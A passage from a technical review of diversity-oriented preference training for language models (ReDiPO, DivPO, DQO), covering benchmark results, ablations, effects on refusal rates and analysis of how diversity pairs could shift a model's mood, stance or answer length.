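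DivPO's chosen answer always scores at least as high as the rejected one, but ReDiPO's may score up to 6 points lower. That gap could be large. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes its models as Bradley-Terry reward models, so if the scores are well calibrated, people would prefer an answer that scores 6 points higher about 99.8% of the time. Samuel and colleagues describe the limit as relative to the spread of scores they observed, not as an absolute standard.

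The last step is ordinary DPO, starting from the instruct model and training only LoRA's added matrices. β was 0.03 for Qwen and Olmo and 0.10 for Llama. ReDiPO also smooths the labels, treating each as having a 5% chance of being wrong. For a single pair, the loss is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by log(0.95 / 0.05), or 2.9. With β at 0.03, reaching that difference would multiply the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by about e⁹⁸, so the model could end up naming wrestling as repetitively as it once named boxing.

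The method therefore depends on stopping training long before the optimum. Samuel and colleagues made one pass through the pairs and kept the checkpoint with the most varied answers to 100 validation prompts, provided that its quality and safety scores had not fallen too far.

### Results on three models

The table compares ReDiPO with the base and instruct models and with DPO and DivPO trained for the same number of steps. Higher scores are better, except for attack success rate. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

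| Model and training | distinct_k, out of 10 | MT-Bench, out of 10 | IFEval | Attack success rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base Qwen3 4B | 8.78 ± 0.30 | 5.48 ± 0.48 | 0.349 ± 0.040 | 0.413 ± 0.063 | 0.195 ± 0.015 |
| Instruct Qwen3 4B | 2.56 ± 0.39 | 7.45 ± 0.32 | 0.817 ± 0.032 | 0.042 ± 0.025 | 0.288 ± 0.024 |
| with DPO | 2.56 ± 0.35 | 7.11 ± 0.36 | 0.813 ± 0.033 | 0.063 ± 0.029 | 0.282 ± 0.020 |
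| with DivPO | 2.57 ± 0.34 | 7.28 ± 0.35 | 0.832 ± 0.032 | 0.050 ± 0.027 | 0.282 ± 0.020 |
| with ReDiPO | 6.00 ± 0.50 | 7.04 ± 0.35 | 0.812 ± 0.031 | 0.029 ± 0.021 | 0.285 ± 0.021 |
| Base Olmo 3 7B | 8.17 ± 0.40 | 5.01 ± 0.45 | 0.229 ± 0.035 | 0.554 ± 0.067 | 0.146 ± 0.013 |
| Instruct Olmo 3 7B | 5.57 ± 0.58 | 6.92 ± 0.36 | 0.823 ± 0.033 | 0.104 ± 0.037 | 0.140 ± 0.016 |
| with DPO | 5.17 ± 0.58 | 6.70 ± 0.37 | 0.819 ± 0.034 | 0.092 ± 0.035 | 0.140 ± 0.015 |
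| with DivPO | 5.23 ± 0.53 | 7.06 ± 0.33 | 0.828 ± 0.031 | 0.092 ± 0.038 | 0.128 ± 0.016 |
| with ReDiPO | 7.43 ± 0.47 | 6.96 ± 0.35 | 0.843 ± 0.030 | 0.083 ± 0.035 | 0.140 ± 0.015 |
| Base Llama 3.1 8B | 8.79 ± 0.30 | 4.38 ± 0.39 | 0.089 ± 0.025 | 0.525 ± 0.060 | 0.134 ± 0.011 |
| Instruct Llama 3.1 8B | 5.16 ± 0.55 | 6.48 ± 0.37 | 0.743 ± 0.037 | 0.225 ± 0.052 | 0.193 ± 0.017 |
| with DPO | 3.67 ± 0.50 | 6.46 ± 0.36 | 0.645 ± 0.041 | 0.367 ± 0.061 | 0.183 ± 0.014 |
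| with DivPO | 4.97 ± 0.55 | 6.08 ± 0.42 | 0.604 ± 0.041 | 0.250 ± 0.054 | 0.181 ± 0.013 |
| with ReDiPO | 7.42 ± 0.52 | 6.59 ± 0.34 | 0.684 ± 0.041 | 0.192 ± 0.050 | 0.186 ± 0.014 |

ReDiPO raised distinct_k by 134% on Qwen, 33% on Olmo and 44% on Llama. These gains are well outside the intervals and closed 55% to 72% of the gap between the instruct and base models. Unlike diversified DPO on Reddit stories, ReDiPO did not move the other scores far towards the base model's.

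Longer answers don't explain the gain. On the diversity test, Qwen's answers grew from 124 to 156 words with ReDiPO and Olmo's from 122 to 155, but DPO lengthened them by about as much or more without adding variety. Llama's stayed at about 130 words. Samuel and colleagues tried system prompts that asked the instruct models for uncommon or original answers. These gave a distinct_k of 3.75 on Qwen, 6.34 on Olmo and 5.21 on Llama, all below ReDiPO's scores. They did not try asking for a list, which worked well in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*.

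The clearest side effect was on Llama, whose IFEval score fell from 0.743 to 0.684. The intervals for the two scores overlap, but the drop is probably real because, at 5.9 points, it slightly exceeds the margin of error for a difference between independent samples (about 5.5 points). DPO and DivPO lowered the score further, to 0.645 and 0.604, so the extra round of DPO training may have contributed more to the drop than the search for variety. MT-Bench scores fell by 0.41 on Qwen and rose slightly on the other two models, but these changes were all within the uncertainty.

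Olmo's average answer length also fell on other tests, from 342 to 248 words on MT-Bench and from 190 to 121 on IFEval, with no loss of score on either.

### Which parts of the method matter

Samuel and colleagues retrained Olmo several times, each time leaving out or replacing one part of the procedure.

| Version | distinct_k | MT-Bench | IFEval | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | 5.57 | 6.92 | 0.823 | 0.104 |
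| Random choice of pairs | 5.76 | 6.96 | 0.832 | 0.104 |
| No rewriting | 6.64 | 6.81 | 0.826 | 0.100 |
| No limit on reward difference | 7.18 | 6.89 | 0.823 | 0.096 |
| No quality filter | 7.21 | 6.71 | 0.832 | 0.092 |
| Full ReDiPO | 7.43 | 7.05 | 0.843 | 0.083 |

When pairs were chosen at random, only about a tenth of the gain in distinct_k remained, so most of the gain depends on the diversity score. Without the rewriting, 58% of the gain remained. Training on raw base-model answers apparently adds some variety, but fewer of those answers are usable.

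Matching quality is the method's most distinctive idea, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Removing the limit on reward difference changed distinct_k by 0.25 and the attack success rate by 0.013, or about three requests. Both changes are small compared with the intervals in the main table. The MT-Bench score of 7.05 is also doubtful, because the main results list the same model at 6.96. The effect may be small because the quality filter already does most of the matching. If the instruct answers average 20, no answer that passes the filter scores below 17, so a pair can exceed the limit only if one answer scores above 23.

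A stricter limit produced somewhat less variety. With the top 25% of pairs, distinct_k was 6.93 at ε = 1, 7.09 at ε = 3 and 7.43 at ε = 6. Even the strictest setting kept almost three quarters of the gain in variety. MT-Bench scores fell as the limit loosened, from 7.13 to 6.98 and 6.96. Samuel and colleagues state that keeping 25% of the pairs was always best or tied for best, but their figures show slightly more variety with 50% at ε = 1 and ε = 3.

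Samuel and colleagues never ran the most important comparison, which would apply the same diversity score and pairing rule to the instruct model's answers alone. They theorize that these answers are too uniform to learn from, but the ablations can't separate the effect of the base model's answers from the effect of a better rule for choosing pairs. The instruct model did name judo and karate once each, so a pool of 16 of its own answers might have been enough to teach Llama some variety.

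### Why DivPO appeared to add nothing

In this rerun, DivPO lowered distinct_k by 6% on Olmo and 4% on Llama compared with the instruct models, with a 0% change on Qwen. Lanchantin and colleagues had reported large gains, but much of the difference arises because their headline figures compare DivPO with DPO rather than with the instruct models. In the rerun, DivPO also scored 35% higher than DPO on Llama (4.97 against 3.67).

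DivPO's original gains on keywords and general requests were much smaller when measured against the starting model, and Li and colleagues found fewer distinct answers after DivPO training than before it. These results suggest that on general prompts DivPO mainly avoids the loss of variety that DPO causes.

In the persona experiment, DivPO more than doubled the starting model's diversity, which is harder to reconcile with the rerun. A plausible reason for the difference is that Lanchantin and colleagues trained and tested on the same prompt, while Samuel and colleagues trained on thousands of prompts and tested on 100 others. The persona experiment also used fresh answers throughout training, but that isn't the main reason, because DivPO nearly doubled diversity with fixed pairs too.

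The two teams also built their pairs differently. Lanchantin and colleagues sampled 100 answers per story title at temperature 1 and kept one pair for each title. The code for the rerun draws 16 answers from each model at temperature 0.9 and uses top-p sampling to leave out the least likely tokens. This removes some of the rare answers that DivPO is supposed to find. The code can also keep several pairs per prompt.

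The rerun also changed the diversity criterion for the keyword task, dividing the answer's log-probability by its length, whereas Lanchantin and colleagues used the log-probability of the whole answer. If "judo" is less likely than "boxing" by 3 nats, the average changes by only 0.15 in a 20-token sentence, so unusual phrasing can outweigh an unusual choice of sport.

Samuel and colleagues describe DivPO's pool only as "candidates", so it is unclear whether DivPO could choose from the rewritten base answers. If it could, ReDiPO's advantage must come mostly from how it chooses pairs; otherwise, the advantage may come from its larger pool. On Qwen, neither DPO nor DivPO changed distinct_k by more than 0.01, so that model is a poor test of the difference between them.

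### Refusals gained and lost

The attack success rates come from direct requests in HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts on topics such as cybercrime, misinformation and harassment. ReDiPO had the lowest rate on all three models, but its intervals overlap with the instruct model's every time. Samuel and colleagues also counted how many requests changed outcome after training. The first number in each table cell counts requests that the instruct model handled safely and the trained model did not, and the second counts the reverse.

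| Training | Qwen3 4B | Olmo 3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4 / 2 | 4 / 3 | 40 / 4 |
| DivPO | 1 / 1 | 4 / 6 | 23 / 17 |
| ReDiPO | 1 / 4 | 4 / 9 | 7 / 15 |

The damage from DPO on Llama is clear. ReDiPO's improvement on the same model is less certain, because an imbalance at least as large as 15 to 7 would arise by chance about 13% of the time. Across the three models, ReDiPO made 28 answers safe and 12 unsafe, which is better evidence of a real improvement, although the models were tested on the same requests, so the results aren't independent. A few of the counts for DPO and DivPO don't quite match the attack success rates in the main results.

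DPO may have done more harm because its training pairs had the largest differences in instruction-following score. Training on them rewarded doing what the prompt asked, and this behavior could extend to harmful prompts. ReDiPO's pairs differ less in that score, so they should reinforce compliance less.

One prompt asked for an edit that blamed left-wing groups for the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. The DPO and DivPO versions of Olmo produced it with a disclaimer, while the ReDiPO version refused. The ReDiPO version of Qwen also refused to write a persuasive article that played down foreign military involvement in the Syrian war. Some users would consider that request legitimate, and Samuel and colleagues did not test for needless refusals. Widespread refusal is unlikely, since the Arena-Hard scores hardly changed.

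The sampling settings leave a larger gap in the evidence. On HarmBench, each model gave one answer per prompt, always picking the most likely next token, whereas the diversity test used ten samples at temperature 1. ReDiPO is designed to make less likely answers more common, so its effect on safety could differ when users sample repeatedly. If a model refuses by default but complies in 5% of samples, ten samples have about a 40% chance of including at least one harmful answer.

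### What distinct_k leaves out

The main result rests on a single measure of diversity, distinct_k from *NoveltyBench* (2025), which counts the different answers using a classifier trained on 1,000 human-labelled pairs. This count does not measure quality. The base models have the highest distinct_k in the comparison, but Llama's base answers about combat sports included two that only said "martial arts" and one that defined combat sports.

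The benchmark has a second measure that includes quality. As *String Seed of Thought* (2025) describes it, the formula is

utility_k = (1 − p) / (1 − p^k) · Σ_i p^(i−1) · new_i · u_i, with p = 0.8

Here new_i is 1 if answer i differs in meaning from all earlier answers and 0 otherwise, and u_i is its quality. The factor p represents a user's patience. With ten answers, the first has weight 0.22 and the last 0.03.

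Samuel and colleagues report only distinct_k. The other benchmarks measured quality on single answers, mostly with greedy decoding, so none of them scored the samples in which the extra variety appeared. Adding utility_k would not fully solve this, because its usual quality scorer belongs to the same Skywork family as the reward model that filtered ReDiPO's training data. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) uses a newer version of the benchmark, in which an outside language model groups and scores the answers.

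The monsters also suggest that counting distinct answers can overstate a model's diversity. Samuel and colleagues count ten distinct monsters in ten answers from the ReDiPO version of Qwen, the same as from the base model. The monsters do vary more than before, and include a spider of porous stone that guarded a library and a pool of stillness that absorbs light. But most are still about fading light, lost children or forgotten memories, and three of the children are called Elara.

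The original loss would also look different under other measures. Olmo's instruct model has 68% of the base model's distinct_k. Karouzos and colleagues, who used more tasks and a lower temperature, found that the Vendi score for the same family fell from about 3.4 effectively different answers to 1.8, or 53% of the base model's score.

Each result comes from one training run, so the confidence intervals measure how much the scores depend on the choice of test prompts, but not how much they would vary between runs. LoRA changes only part of a model, so full training might produce larger gains or more damage.

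It is also unclear whether ReDiPO works on models larger than 8 billion parameters. Larger models also lose variety in post-training. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5 up to 72B and Llama 3 up to 70B on stories that began "Once upon a time". The instruct models were less varied than their base models, and larger instruct models were mostly less varied than smaller ones.

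### Other ways to use the base model

A developer can also recover a base model's answers without new preference pairs. The method in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) chooses whether the base model or the aligned model supplies each token. On NoveltyBench, this provided 39.9% of the best trade-offs between diversity and quality, compared with 28.6% for the aligned model alone and 11.4% for the base model. It requires both models to answer each question, whereas ReDiPO needs no extra computation after training.

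*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) instead restores the pretrained weights in a selected block of a post-trained model's layers. On open-ended questions, this gave the most varied answers in all three model families tested while keeping precision high, including when the prompt asked for several answers with their probabilities. Restoring the same number of layers at the beginning or end of the network worked less well.

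## How diversity pairs can teach unwanted preferences about content

DivPO, diversified DPO and ReDiPO are all meant to increase variety through labels or weights on single answers. But variety is a property of a set of answers. Ten answers that all say "judo" are as monotonous as ten that all say "boxing", though no single answer is varied or monotonous by itself. The DPO loss has no term for the set, because each implicit reward depends on a single answer.

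A developer may mark judo as the winner over boxing because judo is the rarer answer. A developer who thought judo was the better answer would label the pair the same way, and the loss would be identical. Training on such pairs could therefore make a model's answers more varied, or it could replace one favourite answer with another.

No published experiment seems to have measured whether diversity-oriented pairs shift the topics, mood, tone or politics of a model's answers. The risk follows from how the loss works, but the evidence for it is indirect, and some of it suggests that the effect in practice is smaller than is mathematically possible.

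### When judo always beats boxing

Asked ten times to name a combat sport, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct said boxing eight times and judo once. Suppose that boxing really is 8 times as likely as judo, that β is 0.1, and that judo wins every pair in which the two meet. Suppose also that training changes only the balance between these two answers. The gap between their implicit rewards is then

gap = 0.1 · log( new odds of judo over boxing / old odds )

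| Gap | DPO loss | Judo compared with boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | one eighth as likely |
| 0.208 | 0.595 | equally likely |
| 0.5 | 0.474 | 19 times as likely |
| 1 | 0.313 | about 2,750 times as likely |

A developer who wants variety would like training to stop at a gap of 0.208, where the two sports have equal shares. At that point the loss has fallen by only about 0.1, and the push to widen the gap is still 90% as strong as at the start, so training can easily overshoot. A lower β makes training overshoot sooner. With a β of 0.03, the value that Samuel and colleagues used for two of their three models, a gap of 0.208 would make judo 128 times as likely as boxing.

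A model might instead generalise from such pairs that improbable answers win, whatever their content. Its implicit reward would then be −c · log π_ref(y | x) plus a constant, for some positive c. Solving for the model gives

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 − c/β)

If c is between 0 and β, this is a flatter version of the reference distribution, similar to SPL's target. At c = β all answers are equally likely. Above β the exponent is negative, so the answers that were rarest under the reference become the most common. SPL's two coefficients fix the exponent in advance. But if the rarer answer wins every pair, a larger c always lowers the loss, so training can push even the intended preference for rarer answers too far.

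DPO can learn a flatter distribution from pairs if the labels have the right proportions. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, derived what those proportions are. If the winners are ordinary samples from the reference model, the losers should come from the distribution

π_loser(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · ( π_ref(y) / π_target(y) )^β

Suppose that boxing and judo are the only two answers and the target is an even split. Boxing would then make up 89% of the winners and 91% of the losers, and judo would win only 55% of the pairs that contain both. An answer 100 times rarer than its rival would win 61% of such pairs. In a simulation that used a list of categories instead of answers, Won and colleagues built pairs with this formula, using a flattened version of the reference distribution as the target, and DPO reached it. The formula requires the reference model's odds and a chosen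 target, and nobody has these for short stories. Still, it shows that the usual rule, under which the rarer answer always wins, is far from one that would produce an even split.

Fresh sampling can limit this effect, because the criterion starts to prefer boxing once judo has become the more common answer. But this corrects only what the diversity criterion measures. In the persona experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues, switching from fixed to fresh pairs raised the share of distinct cities from 27.9% to 45.4% with the word-frequency criterion. With model probability, the share stayed between 29% and 30%. The word-frequency criterion often compared cities directly, whereas model probability scored the whole persona, so a persona with a common city could be preferred for its unusual first name. An even split is also not always desirable. If one answer in twenty contains a false claim, making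 false claims as common as true ones makes the model worse.

Stopping early limits the overshoot as well. Samuel and colleagues chose their checkpoints by variety, so they would probably have rejected a model that had only swapped boxing for judo. But they could easily have kept a model whose stories had different plots but all ended badly. Their safety requirement was also loose, because a checkpoint could qualify even if its share of safe answers was up to 15 percentage points lower than the instruct model's.

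The one relevant sample in the paper shows no overshoot. In ten responses after ReDiPO training, Llama named boxing four times, wrestling and karate twice each, and judo and Brazilian jiu-jitsu once each. A developer would want this result, but it comes from only one prompt.

### From a single answer to a recurring feature

A preference for judo affects few prompts. When thousands of prompts each contribute a few pairs, any particular answer appears too rarely for the model to learn much about it. The model is more likely to learn features that winning answers share across many prompts.

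If most of a model's stories end happily, unhappy endings are unusual on nearly every prompt, so a diversity criterion will tend to favour them. Suppose the unhappy story wins 60% of the pairs in which only one story ends happily. If the model predicts the winner from the ending alone, the DPO loss is lowest at an implicit reward gap of log(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.405. With β at 0.1, reaching that gap multiplies the odds of an unhappy ending by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58.

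The arithmetic is the same as when readers prefer the story that opens with dialogue in 60% of pairs, but here no reader needs to prefer unhappy endings, because the diversity criterion produced the labels. The table shows the effect of other shares for a model that ended 10% of its stories unhappily before training.

| Share of these pairs won by the unhappy story | Change in odds | Unhappy endings after training |
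|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | 10% |
| 52% | 2.2 times | 20% |
| 55% | 7.4 times | 45% |
| 60% | 58 times | 87% |
| 70% | 4,800 times | 99.8% |

A share of about 55% would do roughly what the developer wants, while 60% would make unhappy endings normal rather than occasional. Small imbalances can also arise by chance. If a dataset has 1,000 pairs that differ in some irrelevant feature, there is about a one in five chance that one version of the feature wins at least 52% of them.

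The table's figures rest on the strong assumptions that training reaches the optimum and that the ending is the model's only clue to the winner, so they are not a forecast for any real dataset. Real training usually stops well before the optimum, and the model has other clues. If unhappy stories tend to contain rare words, and the rare words decide the label, a model that uses both features should give the ending little or no weight. The model can also wrongly attribute another feature's effect to the ending.

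The labels would also cancel out if unhappy endings were rare on half the prompts and common on the other half. The risk is therefore greatest for habits that a model shows everywhere. Developers train many such habits into assistants, including a polite tone, balance on political questions and refusal of dangerous requests. An answer that lacks one of these is unusual on almost any relevant prompt, so a criterion that favours unusual answers will tend to mark it as the winner unless a filter removes it. This may have contributed to the loss of refusals seen in some reruns.

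A feature can spread through a model's answers without lowering the usual diversity scores. Samuel and colleagues count all ten monsters that Qwen3 4B invented after ReDiPO training as distinct. Yet in eight of the ten excerpts they print, something is fractured, shattered, cracked or in shards, such as a watcher of fractured glass, a glimmer of shattered starlight and a spider from a fractured library. The same words appear in only one of the ten monsters from the instruct model and in none from the base model. ReDiPO may have taught the model to prefer broken things while increasing the number of different monsters. But ten answers to one prompt are weak evidence, especially since readers can find some such pattern in almost any set of stories after the fact.

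The sports answers changed in a similar way. Before training, Llama only named the sport. After ReDiPO, eight of its ten answers also described it, for instance by mentioning throws or gloves. ReDiPO's diversity score is based on embedding distance, which can increase when an answer names a different sport or when it adds an explanation. Llama's average answer length across the whole benchmark hardly changed, so the added descriptions may be limited to a few prompts.

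### Length as a test of the argument

Length is the easiest incidental feature to study because researchers often report it and rarely mean to change it when they train for variety.

On AlpacaEval, DivPO made answers shorter than the starting model's 2,643 characters when ρ was between 0.10 and 0.40, but at ρ = 0.50 their average length jumped to 3,878. The length-controlled win rate fell to 31.3%, more than 10 points below its value at any of those lower thresholds. By the usual measures, this was also the most varied model in the experiment. But between ρ = 0.40 and ρ = 0.50, entropy rose by 78% and length by 81%, so entropy per character did not rise, and the increase in measured entropy came from longer answers.

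The diversity criterion may be the cause. Lanchantin and colleagues define the model-probability criterion as −log π(y | x), which sums over an answer's tokens and so tends to favour long answers. Suppose one answer has 500 tokens at an average of 0.5 nats each, and another has 300 tokens at 0.7. The long answer scores 250 and the short one 210, although the short one is less predictable per token. At ρ = 0.50, the criterion is applied to the most answers, so many winners would be long and many losers short.

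This explanation for the longer answers holds only if the criterion was not adjusted for length. Lanchantin and colleagues divided the log-probability by length in the persona experiment and used the total for the keyword stories, but for general requests they mention only "the Probability-based diversity criterion". Their general definition suggests they used the total there too.

Selecting for low model probability can favour long or short answers, depending on whether the developer sums the score over tokens or averages it. When Deshpande and colleagues selected story pairs with DivPO, the winners were about 50 words shorter than the losers, partly because their entropy score favoured short texts. That score was probably a per-token average, since a sum would normally rise with length.

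Even the direction of the formula's bias doesn't reliably predict how a trained model will behave. Samuel and colleagues used the per-token average when they reran DivPO, yet Llama's answers became longer on all five benchmarks. The table gives the average length in words.

| Benchmark | Instruct model | DPO | DivPO | ReDiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoveltyBench | 131 | 150 | 182 | 132 |
| MT-Bench | 288 | 310 | 396 | 285 |
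| IFEval | 264 | 269 | 411 | 266 |
| Arena-Hard | 205 | 218 | 275 | 212 |
| HarmBench | 60 | 123 | 170 | 59 |

Plain DPO also lengthened the answers, so part of the change may come from the reward model. DivPO lengthened them more on every benchmark, which suggests that choosing unusual winners added to the effect. On Qwen and Olmo, DivPO changed length much less. The large increase on HarmBench's harmful requests could mean that the model refused less often or wrote longer refusals.

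Deshpande and colleagues designed a method called Diverse-NS ("Diverse, not Short") so that length would not distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones. They asked a model for a five-sentence story containing three given words, then asked it to redraft the story with less repetition. They used the redraft as the chosen answer and the first draft as the rejected one only if the redraft scored higher on both entropy and quality, was at least as good as the median first draft, and was within five words of its first draft in length. Of the pairs that passed, they kept the 3,000 with the largest gain in entropy. In these pairs, the chosen answers were on average only 1.35 words shorter than the rejected ones.

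The trained models wrote longer stories than before, even though the two stories in each pair were matched for length. Deshpande and colleagues suspect that their dataset contained too many pairs in which both stories were long. Matching removes length as a clue to which story is preferred, but training can still change output length through the texts in the dataset or another feature that correlates with length.

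To check whether their gains in variety were just an effect of length, Deshpande and colleagues collected 800,000 stories, grouped them by word count, and ranked each new story's score only against stories of the same length. On Olmo 2 7B, Diverse-NS improved on the untrained model's ranking for most measures of vocabulary, and by more than DivPO did, though quality fell slightly. The gain over the untrained model is therefore unlikely to be a by-product of length. The comparison with DivPO is weaker evidence about the effect of length control, because the winning stories in Diverse-NS also came from a prompt that asked for less repetition.

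The length results partly support the general argument. They show that diversity training can change a property nobody meant to change, and that the usual measures can count the change as variety. They don't show that a model trained this way will learn to prefer a particular mood or political position.

### Stances and values

The closest evidence on values comes from *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), whose experiments were not about diversity. The paper tracked the stances of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters during training, using 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. At regular intervals, each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

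Supervised fine-tuning largely set the models' stances. Further training on the preference datasets UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF changed them much less, whether with PPO, DPO or SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the pairs, in which the chosen and rejected answers usually take a similar stance and differ mainly in style, such as tone or wordiness. They describe the remaining drift as minimal, but that understates some of the results. After training on UltraFeedback, the share of neutral answers fell by 10 to 13 percentage points with DPO on the three topics they list, and support on climate change rose by 27 points with SimPO.

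To test pairs that differ in stance, one experiment used a larger model to write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. One version of the dataset marked the supportive answers as winners, and the other reversed the labels. On immigration, where the fine-tuned Llama 3B model already leaned towards support, DPO strongly amplified that support when supportive answers won. When opposing answers won, the model moved towards opposition, but opposition did not become its dominant stance.

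The reversed case is more relevant to diversity pairs because the preferred content was rare at the start. It shows that consistent labels can shift a model's stance, and that rare content can be preferred throughout training without becoming dominant. The judo calculation describes where the loss eventually leads, and this run evidently stopped well before that point.

The effect of β supports the same conclusion. A smaller β moves the DPO optimum further from the reference model, but Bhatia and colleagues found less drift with a smaller β. One possible reason is that the gradient of the DPO loss is proportional to β, so a small β can slow training. If a run ends early, training speed may affect drift more than the location of the optimum does.

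Whether diversity pairs would shift values depends on how often the two answers differ in stance, and in which direction. Selecting the most distant answers would probably produce more pairs with opposed stances than UltraFeedback contains. If a model supports some policy in 80% of its answers, opposition would be the unusual stance and would tend to be marked as preferred. But many diversity datasets contain few prompts that invite a stance. ReDiPO's prompts came from brainstorming, creative writing and open questions, and the persona experiment had only one prompt.

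Preference data can move a model's politics when that is the aim. In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on preference pairs selected for a right-leaning view, and the model's position on the Political Compass test shifted to the right. No one has shown that diversity pairs do this by accident. Slocum and colleagues used the Political Compass to study a model trained for variety, but they measured the spread of its answers, and they changed the loss instead of the pairs.

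### How to detect an unwanted preference

The simplest check is to count, before training, how often each side wins among pairs whose answers differ in a feature that matters, such as length, mood or stance. If one side wins a share p of these pairs, and nothing else predicts the winner, its odds would have to change by a factor of ( p / (1 − p) )^(1/β) to fit the labels. The check takes little work, and a classifier can label features that are hard to measure by rule.

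If the count is lopsided, the developer can match the content, for example by pairing only answers that share the feature, such as two stories with unhappy endings. The ending then can't distinguish the winner from the loser, although, as Diverse-NS shows for length, this doesn't guarantee that the trained model will behave as it did before. If all pairs match in their endings, the labels also don't reward varied endings, and a model that nearly always ends stories happily will probably continue to do so. A developer who wants more unhappy endings, but not too many, would do better to adjust how often stories with unhappy endings win.

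To help identify the cause of a shift, a developer can train a second model on the same pairs with winners and losers swapped, as Bhatia and colleagues did for stances. If one model's stories become sadder and the other's become happier, the labels caused the shift. If both become sadder, the texts themselves or the training process are the more likely cause. Comparing the results with plain DPO on the same pool of answers would separate the effect of choosing unusual winners from that of preference training in general.

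This still would not show whether the model has learned to write sad endings or unusual ones, because the unusual endings in the training data are also the sad ones. To find out, the developer needs prompts for which a sad ending is the usual one, such as requests for a tragedy. On these prompts, a model that has learned to write unusual endings should write more happy ones than before, and a model that has learned to prefer sad endings should write fewer.

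*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) warns that an embedding model that predicts people's preferences can pick up an irrelevant feature that happens to correlate with the preferred texts. Such a model appears to work on held-out data of the same kind but fails where the correlation is reversed. For the same reason, testing a language model on held-out prompts from the same source as its training prompts would miss an unwanted preference.

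Tests on unrelated prompts show how far a change extends beyond the training topic. A developer could train on stories, then measure the mood of product reviews, the stance of answers to political questions or the length of recipes. Each prompt needs many samples at the temperature users will get, since a change in less likely answers may not show up in the most likely one. Both the average and the spread of these measurements matter, because greater variety should widen the spread, while a new preference should move the average and may even narrow the spread.

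However, a shift in the average does not prove that the model has learned a new preference. If a model supports a policy 95% of the time, any flattening will make opposition more common. The clearest warning sign is an answer that overtakes one that used to be more likely, because flattening whole-answer probabilities never reverses their order. The sign is less clear for groups of answers, since flattening can make a group of many rare answers more likely than a group of a few common ones.

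The few results on unrelated prompts are mildly encouraging. After Llama 3.1 8B was trained on Diverse-NS story pairs, the share of distinct cities among 100 random personas rose from 33% to 42%, and the share of distinct occupations rose from 41% to 49%. A preference for particular story content is very unlikely to have caused this, so the model seems to have learned something more general. But the samples are small, and on Olmo 2 7B, occupations became more varied while cities became less varied. ReDiPO's large gains also appeared on benchmark prompts outside its training data, which is hard to explain if the model had only learned to prefer particular answers.

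If a model's behavior doesn't change on unrelated prompts, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't learned an unwanted preference. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) found that the effects of offline preference training, in which the pairs stay fixed, often fail to carry over to a new domain without further training there. An unwanted preference might likewise affect every story the model writes without appearing in its recipes. The tests should therefore include prompts close to the training data as well as distant ones.

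If a test reveals a preference, the developer can try to remove it in training. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) proposes a method for preference data with known biases. The method first trains a model to show the bias whenever a trigger appears in the prompt, then adds a term to the main loss that rewards distance from this biased behaviour. In theory, the term mostly affects the biased feature. The method could in principle work on a preference for unhappy endings or broken glass, but like the counting and matching, it works only for features that someone has thought to look for. Scoring a whole group of answers together would avoid the need to identify features in advance, at least for the kinds of sameness that the group score can detect.

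## Scoring a group of answers instead of a pair

A preference pair can't capture how varied a set of answers is, because its loss scores each answer alone. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt, so a developer can compare them and reward each one for how much variety it adds to the group. If most of the answers recommend boxing, one that recommends judo earns extra reward. Once judo becomes the common answer, an answer that recommends boxing earns the extra reward instead.

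### Variety as a volume

*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) proposes Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO). An embedding network turns each of k answers into a vector of length 1, and DQO measures the volume that the vectors span. Two vectors at right angles span a square with an area of 1. As their directions converge, the square flattens into a thin diamond and its area approaches zero.

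To calculate this, DQO puts the similarities between all the answers into a k × k matrix L. The determinant of L is the squared volume. For two answers with similarity s,

det L = 1 · 1 − s · s = 1 − s²,

which is 0.0975 at a similarity of 0.95 and 0.91 at a similarity of 0.30.

In larger groups, the determinant detects clusters that an average distance misses. Suppose four answers form two pairs of near-duplicates, with a similarity of 0.95 within each pair and 0 between the pairs. Their average distance is 0.68 and their determinant is 0.0095. Four answers that all differ moderately, with a similarity of 0.32 between any two, have the same average distance but a determinant of 0.62.

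DQO adds the logarithm of the determinant to the rewards of the group, with a weight α:

J = average over groups of [ Σ r(x, y_i) + α · log det L ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

If two answers are identical, the determinant is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, which would break training. Chen and colleagues therefore add 1 to each number on the diagonal of L, but this also makes the diversity term much weaker. For two answers with similarity s, the determinant becomes 4 − s², and lowering s from 0.95 to 0.30 raises its logarithm by only 0.23, compared with 2.23 before the change.

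Each answer's credit is the amount the logarithm would fall if that answer were removed. Suppose three of four answers recommend Tokyo in identical words and the fourth recommends Budapest, with an embedding at right angles to theirs. The Budapest answer's credit is log 2, or 0.69, and each Tokyo answer's is 0.29. If the model later recommends Budapest three times out of four, each Budapest answer gets 0.29 and the Tokyo answer gets 0.69.

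### DQO's results

Chen and colleagues trained models to recommend a city and give a reason, then sampled each model 100 times. The model trained with GRPO alone recommended Tokyo 97 times and New York 3 times. The model trained with average distance as the diversity term named four cities, and New Orleans and Asheville made up 85 of its 100 answers. The DQO model named eleven cities, led by Budapest with 45 answers, Chiang Mai with 22 and New Orleans with 19. Its answers were still far from evenly spread, and two random recommendations would match about 29% of the time, compared with 38% for the average-distance model and 94% for the GRPO model.

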